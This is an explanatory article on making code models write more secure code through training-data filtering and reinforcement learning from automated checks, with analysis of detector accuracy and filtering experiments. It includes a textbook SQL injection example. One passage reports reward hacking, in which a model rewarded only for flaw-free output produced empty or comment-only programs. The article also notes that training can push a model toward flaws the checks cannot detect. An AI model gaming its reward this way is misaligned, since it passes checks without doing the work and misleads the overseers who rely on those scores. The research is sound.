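# Filtering training data and reinforcement learning from automated checks as ways to make code models write more secure code

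## Why code models write insecure code, and two proposed remedies

Code models are language models that write computer programs, either by continuing code a programmer has begun or by following a description in English. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2021, suggests code inside a programmer's editor. Newer products, called coding agents, let a model search a whole code base, edit its files and run the result. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day.

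Code models often write code that works but contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, numbers each type of flaw. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89.

Two proposed remedies change how the model is trained. Data filtering removes flawed examples before the model learns from them. Reinforcement learning has the model write programs and rewards it for those that pass an automatic check. Both methods rely on automatic checks, which makes their results hard to interpret. If the check finds fewer flaws after training, the model may be writing fewer vulnerabilities overall or only fewer of the kind the check can detect.

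### A database lookup that an attacker can rewrite

Suppose a shop's website fetches a customer's record when someone types in an email address. The records sit in a database, and the site requests them in SQL, the standard language for database queries. An easy way to write the lookup in Python is to paste the address into the text of the query:

```python
def find_customer(cursor, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
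    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

For `ana@example.com` this returns Ana's record. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, and then the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the address early, and everything after it becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true of every row, the database returns the whole customer table. The cure is a parameterized query, which keeps the command and the data apart:

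```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database now compares the attacker's whole string, quotation marks included, with the stored addresses and finds no match.

Both versions return the same record for Ana, so a test suite that tries only ordinary addresses passes both. (An address like `o'brien@example.com` would crash the pasted version, if the tester happened to think of it.)

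### Imitation of public code

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a code model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a very large collection of text and public code. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If 60 of every 100 lookups in the collection paste the address into the query and 40 use a placeholder, the model that fits the data best will paste the address about 60% of the time, even though it can also write the placeholder version.

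OpenAI's paper on Codex, the model family behind the first Copilot, set out this account early. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) predicted that a model trained this way would continue insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could do better. They tested the idea on ordinary bugs. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all contained a subtle mistake. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after the correct ones, so lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation. The gap grew with the size of the model, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

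They had less evidence about security itself. They asked Codex models of various sizes to write code that sets up encryption, and counted the result as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the AES cipher in ECB mode, both of which cryptographers agree to avoid. The models often made these choices, with no clear trend across a tenfold range of model sizes. This is consistent with the models imitating their training data, but a test of two encryption settings is too narrow to establish that.

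A broader test followed within weeks. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a careless continuation would introduce a particular CWE, and collected up to 25 continuations of each from Copilot. They checked the results with CodeQL, a static analyzer (a rule-based tool that inspects code without running it), where they could, and checked the rest by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. This result is the usual starting point for the subject, but it describes a preview version of a 2021 product in situations the researchers picked for their danger. They also did not check whether the programs worked.

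One part of the experiment bears directly on imitation. Pearce and colleagues took a single database task and varied the code around it. In the plain version, 6 of 25 continuations were vulnerable to SQL injection. When a safely written database function was placed above the task, none of the 18 continuations were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when the function was flawed. A comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability did not help, as 12 of 25 continuations were still vulnerable. The samples are small, but the difference between the safe and flawed functions is unlikely to be due to chance.

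Sun and colleagues found the same effect in agents from 2026. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory error had once occurred, removed the code, and had agents rewrite it when similar code elsewhere in the project was either safe or unsafe. Across five models, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Yet when the researchers asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average.

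So models still write flaws that they can recognize. In this experiment, though, the flaws come from the project the agent is working on, and filtering the training data doesn't change a customer's own code. Filtering might make a model less likely to paste input into queries in general, but that wouldn't necessarily make it less likely to copy the same flaw from the project's existing code.

### Scan, delete, train

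Chen and colleagues already listed both remedies among their ideas for further work. They suggested removing buggy or insecure code from the pretraining data, and using reinforcement learning in which human raters, helped by automated tests, supply the reward.

To filter training data, engineers run a detector, meaning any automatic check that labels code as flawed or not, over the training set, delete what it flags, and train on the remainder. They can do this before pretraining or before fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) favours filtering early, arguing that correcting a model after it has absorbed insecure patterns in pretraining is "an uphill battle". The argument is plausible, but testing it directly is expensive because it means pretraining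 the same model twice.

The effect of filtering depends first on the detector's recall, the share of real flaws it flags. In the imagined collection of 60 pasted lookups and 40 safe ones, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data pastes 60% of the time without filtering. A detector with 90% recall and no false alarms leaves 6 pasted lookups beside the 40 safe ones, which lowers the rate to 13%. With 50% recall, 30 pasted lookups remain and the rate is 43%. Real models do not copy frequencies this exactly, but they still learn from the flaws the detector misses.

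A detector also needs high precision, meaning that a large share of its alarms point to real flaws, because every false alarm deletes good code. A crude detector that flagged anything touching a database would remove safe lookups that use placeholders along with unsafe ones that paste user input into the query, leaving the model few examples of placeholders to learn from. The detector's rules must also be current. Pearce and colleagues found Copilot protecting passwords with MD5, which programmers once considered secure but no longer do, and a detector with outdated rules would let such code through.

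### Generate, check, reward, update

Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model can already write programs. The model generates solutions to a task, and an automatic check gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. An update then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well, and the process repeats with new tasks. In the lookup example, a pasted query might score 0 and a parameterized query 1. After enough rounds, the model should routinely write parameterized queries, even if pasted ones were more common in its training data.

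A check for flaws is not enough by itself. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in early experiments that a model rewarded only for the absence of flaws learned to produce programs that were empty or contained only comments, since a scanner finds no flaws in them. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They therefore combined the security score with the share of unit tests that the program passes. A unit test is a short automatic check that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer.

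Reinforcement learning needs a better detector than filtering does. In filtering, the detector checks code that people wrote before the filter existed, and any flaw it misses stays in the data. In reinforcement learning, the detector repeatedly checks the model's own output, and each update moves the model towards whatever scores well. If the detector misses flaws at random, this does little harm, because the safe lookup still scores higher on average than the pasted one. But suppose it always catches a query pasted together with a plus sign and overlooks the same query built with Python's string formatting. The formatted version is just as open to attack but gets the full reward, so training doesn't push the model on to the placeholder. Rule-based detectors tend to miss flaws consistently like this, rather than at random.

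### Three ways to grade a program

The same kinds of check that supply a reward can also grade the finished model, and studies of secure code use three of them.

A static analyzer reads the code. For SQL injection, it typically traces how data moves through the program and flags the code if text from a user can reach the database without a safeguard. It is fast, needs no tests written for each task, and can in principle consider every path through the program. But it also misses some unsafe code and flags some safe code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows a CodeQL rule for faulty checks of web addresses that catches two unsafe versions of a function, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a safe one.

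A security unit test runs the code on a hostile input and checks how it behaves. For the lookup, the test would pass in `' OR '1'='1` and check that no records come back. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study that uses this method, stresses that a program fails only if it behaves insecurely under the attack, not because its text resembles a known flaw. Besides the returned value, the tests used by Peng and colleagues measure running time, to catch inputs that make a program hang, and detect illegal memory access.

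With an executed attack, the grader goes further, starting the complete application and sending it malicious requests as an outsider would. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses such attacks, then searches the application's database for unprotected passwords. A successful attack proves that a flaw is real, but a program that withstands every attack may still have a flaw that nobody tested for, so a result from executed attacks is an upper limit on how secure the code is. The same is true of security unit tests, which differ from executed attacks mostly in scale.

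Four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, recur in this literature:

- CyberSecEval, part of Meta's Purple Llama project, takes its tasks from vulnerable open-source code and grades the answers with a static analyzer.
- CWEval has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs, each with tests for function and for security.
- BaxBench asks for complete web backends, the server side of an application, in 392 tasks that it grades with functional tests and executed attacks.
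- SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, consists of 186 requests for new features in real projects, covering 79 CWEs, with functional and security tests that people wrote.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that agents using the strongest current models still write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

### Security rate and joint rate

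CyberSecEval differs from the other three in one respect that affects every result measured with it: it does not test whether the code works. It yields a security rate, the share of programs in which the detector finds no flaw. The other three yield a joint rate, the share that both pass their functional tests and come out as secure. (The joint rate appears as func-sec@k in CWEval and sec_pass@k in BaxBench. With k = 1 it is the plain share of programs; with a larger k it is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

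The two rates can move in opposite directions. Yao and colleagues measured both for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, before and after training with SVEN, a method from 2023 that trains a model further on code selected for security. Their test set, SafeSQL, has 85 tasks that invite SQL injection, and a static analyzer of their own decides what counts as flawed. Their percentages translate into these numbers of programs:

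| Outcome | Original model | After SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw found | 50 | 40 |
| Works, flaw found | 5 | 3 |
| Does not work, no flaw found | 25 | 38 |
| Does not work, flaw found | 5 | 4 |
| **Security rate** | **88.2%** | **91.8%** |
| **Joint rate** | **58.8%** | **47.1%** |

The security rate counts the first and third rows together, and it rose because the third row, programs with no detectable flaws that also don't work, grew by 13. The joint rate counts only the first row, which lost ten programs. A developer who tested every program and discarded those that failed would have been left with 12 fewer programs, and the share with flaws would have fallen slightly, from 5 in 55 to 3 in 43.

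This is one result on a small test set, and SVEN does not always have this effect. On the same tasks, it raised both rates for two smaller models in the same family, whose original security rates were far lower. But the divergence is common enough to matter. Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving generated code on a single model and found that those aimed at security reduced detector alarms far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both working and secure.

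## What automatic security checks catch and miss

Filtering and reinforcement learning both carry the detector's mistakes over into the trained model. How often a detector is wrong depends on how it works and on the code it checks.

### Matching patterns and tracing data

The simplest static analyzers compare code with a list of patterns. Bandit, which handles only Python, parses a program into a syntax tree (a structured outline of its statements) and runs a set of small checks over the tree. Semgrep covers more than 30 languages, and its rules resemble the code they match. A rule for the SQL injection in the customer lookup might look like this:

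```text
$CURSOR.execute("..." + $INPUT + "...")
```

The names with dollar signs stand for any expression, and the dots stand for any text. The rule matches a query concatenated inside the call to `execute`. It does not match a query built with Python's string formatting, or the earlier `find_customer` function, which builds the query on one line and runs it on the next. Rule writers can add patterns for those cases, but each new pattern covers only one more way of writing the same flaw.

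The rule also doesn't check where the inserted value comes from. If the programmer hard-coded the value, no attacker can change it, so the alert is a false alarm.

Data-flow analysis addresses both problems. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL, the best-known example, first converts source code into a database that includes a map of how data moves through the program. Each check is then a query on that database. For SQL injection, the query needs a list of sources, where outsiders' data enters, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm. It also needs a list of safeguards that make the data harmless. Suppose a web page calls the lookup like this:

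```python
def show_customer(request, cursor):
    email = request.args["email"]        # source: a visitor typed this
    return find_customer(cursor, email)
```

CodeQL marks `email` as untrusted at the source and follows it into `find_customer`, where it becomes part of `query`. When `query` reaches `cursor.execute`, a sink, CodeQL raises an alert. In the parameterized version, `email` reaches `execute` only as data, so CodeQL raises none.

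This method depends on its lists. CodeQL does not track data that enters through a function missing from its list of sources. It may also fail to recognize a project's own function for cleaning input, and it then raises a false alarm. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined the ten noisiest CodeQL security queries on 167 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 110 Java projects. In 36.6% of the false alarms, CodeQL had missed a safeguard or a condition that made the dangerous path impossible. Another 29.4% concerned code that ran in a harmless setting, and in 27.6% CodeQL had the wrong boundary between trusted and untrusted data. Rewriting the queries removed 81.8% of the false alarms, but that figure covers alarms the researchers had already studied, not new code.

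### Flaws that leave no trace in the code

Some vulnerabilities consist of something the programmer left out. This function uses a placeholder and is safe from SQL injection:

```python
def show_invoice(request, cursor):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
                   (request.args["id"],))
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

Automatic checks can miss a function that lets any visitor read any customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The function never checks who is asking, but its code contains no dangerous pattern and passes the untrusted number to the database safely. To find the flaw, an analyzer would need information about the business, namely that invoices are private. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorization among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect,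 along with business logic errors and flaws that depend on how the program behaves when it runs.

Other flaws are visible only across several files. CodeQL can connect a source in one file with a sink in another if it has the whole project. But training sets often consist of single functions cut out of their projects, and a model in reinforcement learning often writes one function at a time. If CodeQL has only `find_customer`, it cannot determine whether the `email` argument comes from an untrusted user or from a fixed list. Detectors based on language models have the same difficulty. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) points out that when these detectors are given an isolated function, they raise false alarms because a safeguard is elsewhere in the code, and miss flaws because the triggering condition is elsewhere.

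Code that does not compile is another obstacle. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against using static analyzers as a reward, partly because many of them need complete, compilable programs in languages such as C and C++. They also object that CodeQL is too slow to score the thousands of programs that each training step produces. Semgrep needs no compilation, so it is practical for scanning millions of functions. But a program too broken to parse can count as clean because the analyzer has nothing to report. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard such programs from one of their comparisons.

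Even among flaws that static analysis can find, each tool detects a different set. When *PurpCode* (2025) ran two analyzers on the same model-written code, Amazon's CodeGuru reported 11 of 25 critical CWEs and CodeQL reported 4. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) found that CodeQL and Snyk Code gave different results on C and C++ programs, and attributed this to their separate sets of queries. A model trained to pass one analyzer's checks may therefore still write flaws that another would report.

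### Accuracy on code that people have checked

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on filtering, reports the most favourable figure for Semgrep. Two of the paper's authors judged each of 400 findings drawn at random from those produced by 686 Semgrep rules. They confirmed 391 (97.75%), with a margin of error of five percentage points.

That figure measures precision. It does not show how many flaws Semgrep missed, because nobody inspected the functions it passed. It also mostly reflects findings unrelated to security. More than half of the problems Semgrep found in the training data were violations of good practice, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding, and only about 20% of the flagged functions had a security problem. If security findings made up a fifth of the sample, precision for security could be as low as about 89%, because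 all nine false alarms could have been among those findings.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct alarm. One function in the experiment hashes a vehicle's listing number with the outdated MD5 algorithm, and Semgrep reports a risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327). Whether an attacker could gain anything from the use of MD5 depends on what the hash is for.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) also measured recall in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. They used 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 security-sensitive tasks, each designed to elicit one CWE. One reviewer checked every program for that CWE, and a second independently checked 108 of them. The two agreed almost completely (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

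Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but often not the same ones. Its recall was 54% and its precision 52%. In round numbers, it flagged 225 of the 420 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 205 of the 660 secure ones. The totals were close because the 195 vulnerable programs it missed nearly offset the false alarms. CodeQL had higher precision (67%) but lower recall (34%). Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 76% and lowered recall to 30%.

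So a security rate measured with Semgrep might be about right on average even when Semgrep's individual verdicts are poor. But filters and rewards act on individual verdicts, so an accurate average helps them little. The reviewers looked only for the CWE each task targeted, so the study does not show how well the tools detected other flaws.

### Flawed and repaired versions of the same code

A harder test is whether a detector can tell vulnerable code from fixed code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on nearly 20,000 C and C++ cases, about half of them vulnerable and half fixed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. The results were similar with only its security rules, at 45.8% and 47.0%. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random vulnerable case above a random fixed one, was 0.495. That is no better than random guessing, and it stayed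 close to 0.5 in every year of the sample. This is probably because a security fix in C often adds a single check on the size of some data and leaves in place the risky operation that the rule matches.

Wu and colleagues tested detectors based on language models on four benchmarks of 870 to 6,668 samples each. Their own detector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on labelled examples of flawed and sound code, averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. GPT-4.1 averaged 59% precision and 76% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52% and 88%. The researchers report that static analyzers were slower and less accurate than their detector on the same benchmarks.

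These averages are probably close to what a detector would score by flagging every sample. Datasets of this kind usually pair each flawed snippet with its patched version. If half of the samples are sound, flagging everything would give 50% precision and 100% recall. The F1 score, a standard average of the two, would be 66.7%. The trained detector's average F1 is 67.9%, and the two commercial models score slightly below 66.7%. Under the same assumption, the trained detector flags 56% of sound code. It does worst on PrimeVul, a set of C and C++ functions, where it would flag about 80% of the patched functions and 81% of the flawed ones. It separates flawed from sound code much better on R2Vul, another benchmark, with 73% precision and 71% recall.

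The researchers also told the detector which CWE to look for. Without that hint, its average precision fell to 54% and its recall to 79%. The hint is available in reinforcement learning because Wu and colleagues wrote each training task to provoke a particular CWE, but someone filtering a corpus would not know which flaw a file might contain.

Even these scores may be too high. Li and colleagues found that judging a detector only by its yes-or-no answers largely overstates its ability, because the detector gets credit for a correct verdict even when its explanation identifies the wrong flaw.

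Tests on fixed code are more relevant to rewards than to filtering. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of the same function, and the detector has to tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones. In filtering, most of the sound code has nothing to do with any vulnerability, so the detector can easily pass it, as with a function that formats dates.

### Alarms compared with tests and attacks

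Lunghi and colleagues compared static alerts with independent evidence of insecurity. They had three models write Python programs, kept those that worked, and ran Semgrep and Bandit on them. Three benchmarks supplied the verdicts:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security unit tests.
- BaxBench, restricted to 84 Python tasks, uses executed attacks.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, selected because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, and uses a language model as the judge.

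On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, but the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy they flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs, but only because they flagged most programs, secure or not. The verdicts on RiskyPy are also uncertain, since two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of its programs as secure or insecure agreed on only 33. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers had an easier task because they were looking for one named flaw.

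The table lists the main accuracy figures. Precision means little unless the reader knows what share of the programs were flawed, because flagging programs at random would give a precision equal to that share.

| Detector | Code tested | Share flawed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | GPT-4o programs (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | GPT-4o programs (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 39% | 67% | 34% |
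| Semgrep, security rules | C and C++ cases (*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*) | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| Trained language model | Average of four benchmarks (Wu and colleagues) | about 50% | 59% | 81% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench (Lunghi and colleagues) | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| Semgrep or Bandit | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy (Lunghi and colleagues) | 46% | 48% | 94% |

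By this measure, CodeQL's alarms were the most informative, although it missed two-thirds of the vulnerable programs. On BaxBench, a program that Semgrep or Bandit flagged was no more likely to be exploitable than one chosen at random.

### Alerts that contradict the task

A false alarm is harmful when it flags something the program has to do. Lunghi and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether alerts could help a model while it writes code. In one method, called Steering, software runs Semgrep after each new line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore recommendations that conflict with the task.

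BaxBench requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting as risky. Models that followed the alert typically switched to an address that only the same machine can reach, so nobody could use the application. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting despite the instruction to put the task first.

For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, Steering had these effects on BaxBench:

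| Share of programs | Without alerts | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 34.1% | 3.6% |
| Successfully attacked | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Working and secure (joint rate) | 38.9% | 28.6% |

The joint rate fell by about ten points. The first two rows look like an improvement in security, but an attack also fails when it cannot reach the server.

Alerts did help when they suited the task. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the same model's joint rate from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own work, without an analyzer, raised it nearly as much, to 63.5%. Across four ways of using alerts and three models, the share of RiskyPy programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. According to the judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two of them.

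None of this involved training, but the same conflict would arise in training. A filter using this rule would delete examples of servers that correctly accept outside connections. A reward based on it would favour servers that nobody can reach, unless the score also included functional tests that connect from outside.

### What a filter leaves in the data

To see how these errors affect a training set, suppose a corpus has 10,000 programs, 10% of them flawed. The detector catches 60% of the flawed programs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

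| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Deleted | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Remaining | 400 | 8,550 | 8,950 |

Filtering cuts the share of flawed programs from 10% to 4.5% (400 of 8,950). 43% of the deleted programs are sound (450 of 1,050). If the engineers run the same detector on the remaining programs, it flags none of them, although 400 are flawed.

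The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of flawed programs for each sound one:

```text
odds after = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)
```

Filtering therefore lowers the share of vulnerable code only if the detector flags a higher percentage of vulnerable code than of secure code. At the accuracy Firouzi and Ghafari measured, filtering with Semgrep would reduce the vulnerable share of their programs from 39% to 30% and delete 31% of the secure ones. Filtering with CodeQL would reduce it to 32% and delete 11%. On the C and C++ cases, where Semgrep flagged slightly more fixed code than vulnerable code, filtering with Semgrep would slightly increase the vulnerable share.

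The calculation describes the contents of the corpus. It predicts what the model will write only if the model reproduces the proportions in the data, the missed flaws resemble the deleted ones, and false alarms fall evenly on all sound code. None of these assumptions holds in real training. A model fine-tuned on filtered data has already learned from unfiltered data in pretraining. The surviving flaws are mostly kinds the detector cannot recognize, so the model may stop pasting user input into queries but still omit authorization checks.

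False alarms are also much more common in security-sensitive code. In the Python corpus that Improta and colleagues scanned, Semgrep reported security problems in about 1% of 4.4 million functions, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the secure ones. On Firouzi and Ghafari's security-sensitive tasks, it wrongly flagged 31% of the secure code. A filter may therefore delete very little of a corpus but still remove much of the secure code that handles databases, passwords or files.

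### What a reward leaves in the model

Suppose a model writes secure code 60% of the time, code with detectable flaws 30% of the time, and code with undetectable flaws 10% of the time. 40% of its code is flawed, but the detector flags only 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards every program that passes, including the 10% with undetectable flaws.

In an idealized outcome, the trained model writes only programs that pass, and the relative proportions of those programs don't change. Secure code is still six times as common as code with undetectable flaws, so the share of flawed code is 10 / (60 + 10), or 14%. This is a real improvement from 40%, but it is smaller than the reported one, because the detector finds no flaws in the remaining code. Undetectable flaws have become more common, rising from 10% to 14%.

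Sampling programs from the original model and discarding those that fail the check can give the same result without any training. In theory, reinforcement learning also approaches this result if the training includes a small penalty for departing from the original model, as many methods do.

The example assumes that the detector never flags secure code, and that training removes every detectable flaw without otherwise changing what the model writes. Real detectors raise false alarms. If this one also rejected a third of the secure programs, 40 secure and 10 flawed programs would remain, and 20% of the trained model's code would be flawed. Training also usually stops before it has removed every detectable flaw.

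The assumption about unchanged odds is the least realistic, because each update to a model changes how it writes many programs at once. If every program with a detectable flaw became secure, 10% of the code would still be flawed. The rate could fall further if the model learned a general habit, such as checking all input, that also prevented flaws the detector cannot find. But if the model learned to replace each detectable flaw with an undetectable one, the true rate would still be 40%. The detector would find no flaws in any of these cases, so telling them apart requires a different check from the one used for the reward.

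## Experiments that remove or add flawed training examples

Researchers can calculate how a filter changes a corpus, but they need an experiment to find out how it affects a model trained on that corpus. They usually train two copies of a model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, with everything else kept the same, and then compare the code the two copies write.

### Two copies of DeepSeek-Coder

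Improta and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They extracted about 73 million functions with docstrings from Python files in The Stack, a public collection of open-source code. A docstring is the description a programmer writes at the top of a function. They cut each docstring down to the sentences about what the function does. They also stripped comments from the code and discarded tests, placeholders and very long functions. This left 5.5 million pairs of description and function, of which they used 4,413,130 for training and kept 551,641 for the final test.

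The researchers then scanned the training functions with 686 Semgrep rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and reported syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%). Deleting both groups left 4,156,154 functions.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the filtered set, with one pass through the data each. Each run took about 48 hours on three graphics cards. Both copies and the original model then wrote a function for each of the 551,641 test descriptions, and Semgrep scanned the results.

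| | Original model | Fine-tuned on full data | Fine-tuned on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests, so one percentage point is about two problems. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies could easily be due to chance. Filtering cut the share of flagged functions by 63% with no measurable loss of ability. The filtered copy also made slightly fewer syntax errors, so the drop in flagged functions was not caused by code that Semgrep could not read.

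### The smaller fall in security findings

The drop from 5.85% to 2.16% covers every kind of problem in Semgrep's rules, not only security. Improta and colleagues report each model's total findings and the percentage in each category. From these figures, the copy trained on full data had about 5,030 security findings (6.87% of 73,251), and the filtered copy had about 2,760 (12.29% of 22,466).

| Category | Original model | Full data | Filtered data | Change from full to filtered |
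|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| **Security** | **5,150** | **5,030** | **2,760** | **−45%** |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All findings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Security findings fell by 45%, from about 9 per 1,000 functions to 5, while total findings fell by 69%. Security findings made up less than 5% of the overall drop. Two-thirds of it came from maintainability problems, such as a missing pair of parentheses after a function's name or an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing.

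These are counts of findings, and one function can have several. Improta and colleagues did not report how many functions had at least one security finding, so the number of vulnerable functions could have fallen by somewhat more or less than 45%.

The experiment used the same scanner to choose which functions to delete and to grade the output, which makes the real fall in vulnerabilities harder to estimate. If Semgrep detects half of the vulnerabilities in the code written by the full-data copy, roughly the recall that Firouzi and Ghafari measured, and all its alarms are correct, that code has about 5,030 undetected vulnerabilities in addition to the 5,030 detected ones. If filtering did not change the number of undetected ones, the total would drop by 23%, from 10,060 to 7,790. If training on cleaner code also reduced the vulnerabilities that Semgrep cannot detect, the fall would be larger.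 The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

Removing a finding also doesn't always remove a vulnerability. In the vehicle-listing function mentioned earlier, the copy trained on filtered data used SHA-256, a stronger hash than the MD5 used by the copy trained on the full data, but that change may not have made the function more secure.

### Why flaws remained

The filtered training set contained no functions that Semgrep had flagged, yet the model trained on it still wrote code with 2,760 security findings. DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining data probably explains much of this, but Improta and colleagues could not examine that data because the developers have not published it. Fine-tuning on the filtered functions did reduce the findings well below the original model's 5,150, while fine-tuning on the full set barely changed the count. The original model's count may be too low, however,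 because 15% of its functions had syntax errors and Semgrep may have missed problems in them.

Models also make mistakes of their own. Improta and colleagues found that useless `if` statements were common in the generated code but say people rarely write them, so copying alone is unlikely to explain them. Security flaws can arise in a similar way. A model can learn from one function how to read a web address and from another how to fetch files, then combine the two into a program that fetches any file a visitor asks for, even if both functions were harmless in their original programs.

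The statistical test in the paper gives a rough idea of how much the two copies' mistakes overlapped. For each description on which only the filtered copy wrote a flagged function, there were 6.37 on which only the full-data copy did. Together with the percentages in the first table, this implies the following numbers:

| Semgrep flagged the function written by | Approximate number of descriptions |
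|---|---|
| Only the full-data copy | 24,100 |
| Only the filtered copy | 3,800 |
| Both copies | 8,100 |

About a third of the filtered copy's flagged functions were therefore on tasks where the full-data copy had passed. Some of this is ordinary variation between models, but it still means that filtering did not just remove flaws from an otherwise unchanged set of programs.

The experiment covers one small model and one programming language, with a single training run on each dataset. Improta and colleagues deleted functions that the detector flagged for any reason, so the result does not show the effect of deleting only the roughly 1% flagged for security problems. The test descriptions came from ordinary code, much of which gives a programmer no chance to write a vulnerability. HumanEval measured ability on a separate set of problems, so the experiment does not show how often the model's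 code was both correct and secure. They published their code and data, so another group could repeat the grading with a different detector.

### A smaller pair of models

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, looked at security alone. They used a quarter of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a public dataset of functions paired with descriptions. Bandit flagged 6,965 of the 113,811 functions, or 6%. The researchers removed these, then fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5 on the full data and another on the filtered data, with five passes each. CodeT5 is an older and much weaker model than DeepSeek-Coder.

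Xia and Alalfi wrote five requests that invite well-known vulnerabilities and sent each one to both models three times. Each model gave the same answer to a request all three times, so there were only five pairs of programs to compare. They judged the programs by hand and also ran Bandit on them.

| Request | Trained on full data | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Encrypts nothing | Encrypts nothing |
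| Look up a user in a database | Open to SQL injection, needs corrections to run | Uses placeholders, needs corrections to run |
| Run a shell command | Runs no command | Runs no command |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
| Load data from a file | Safe | Safe |

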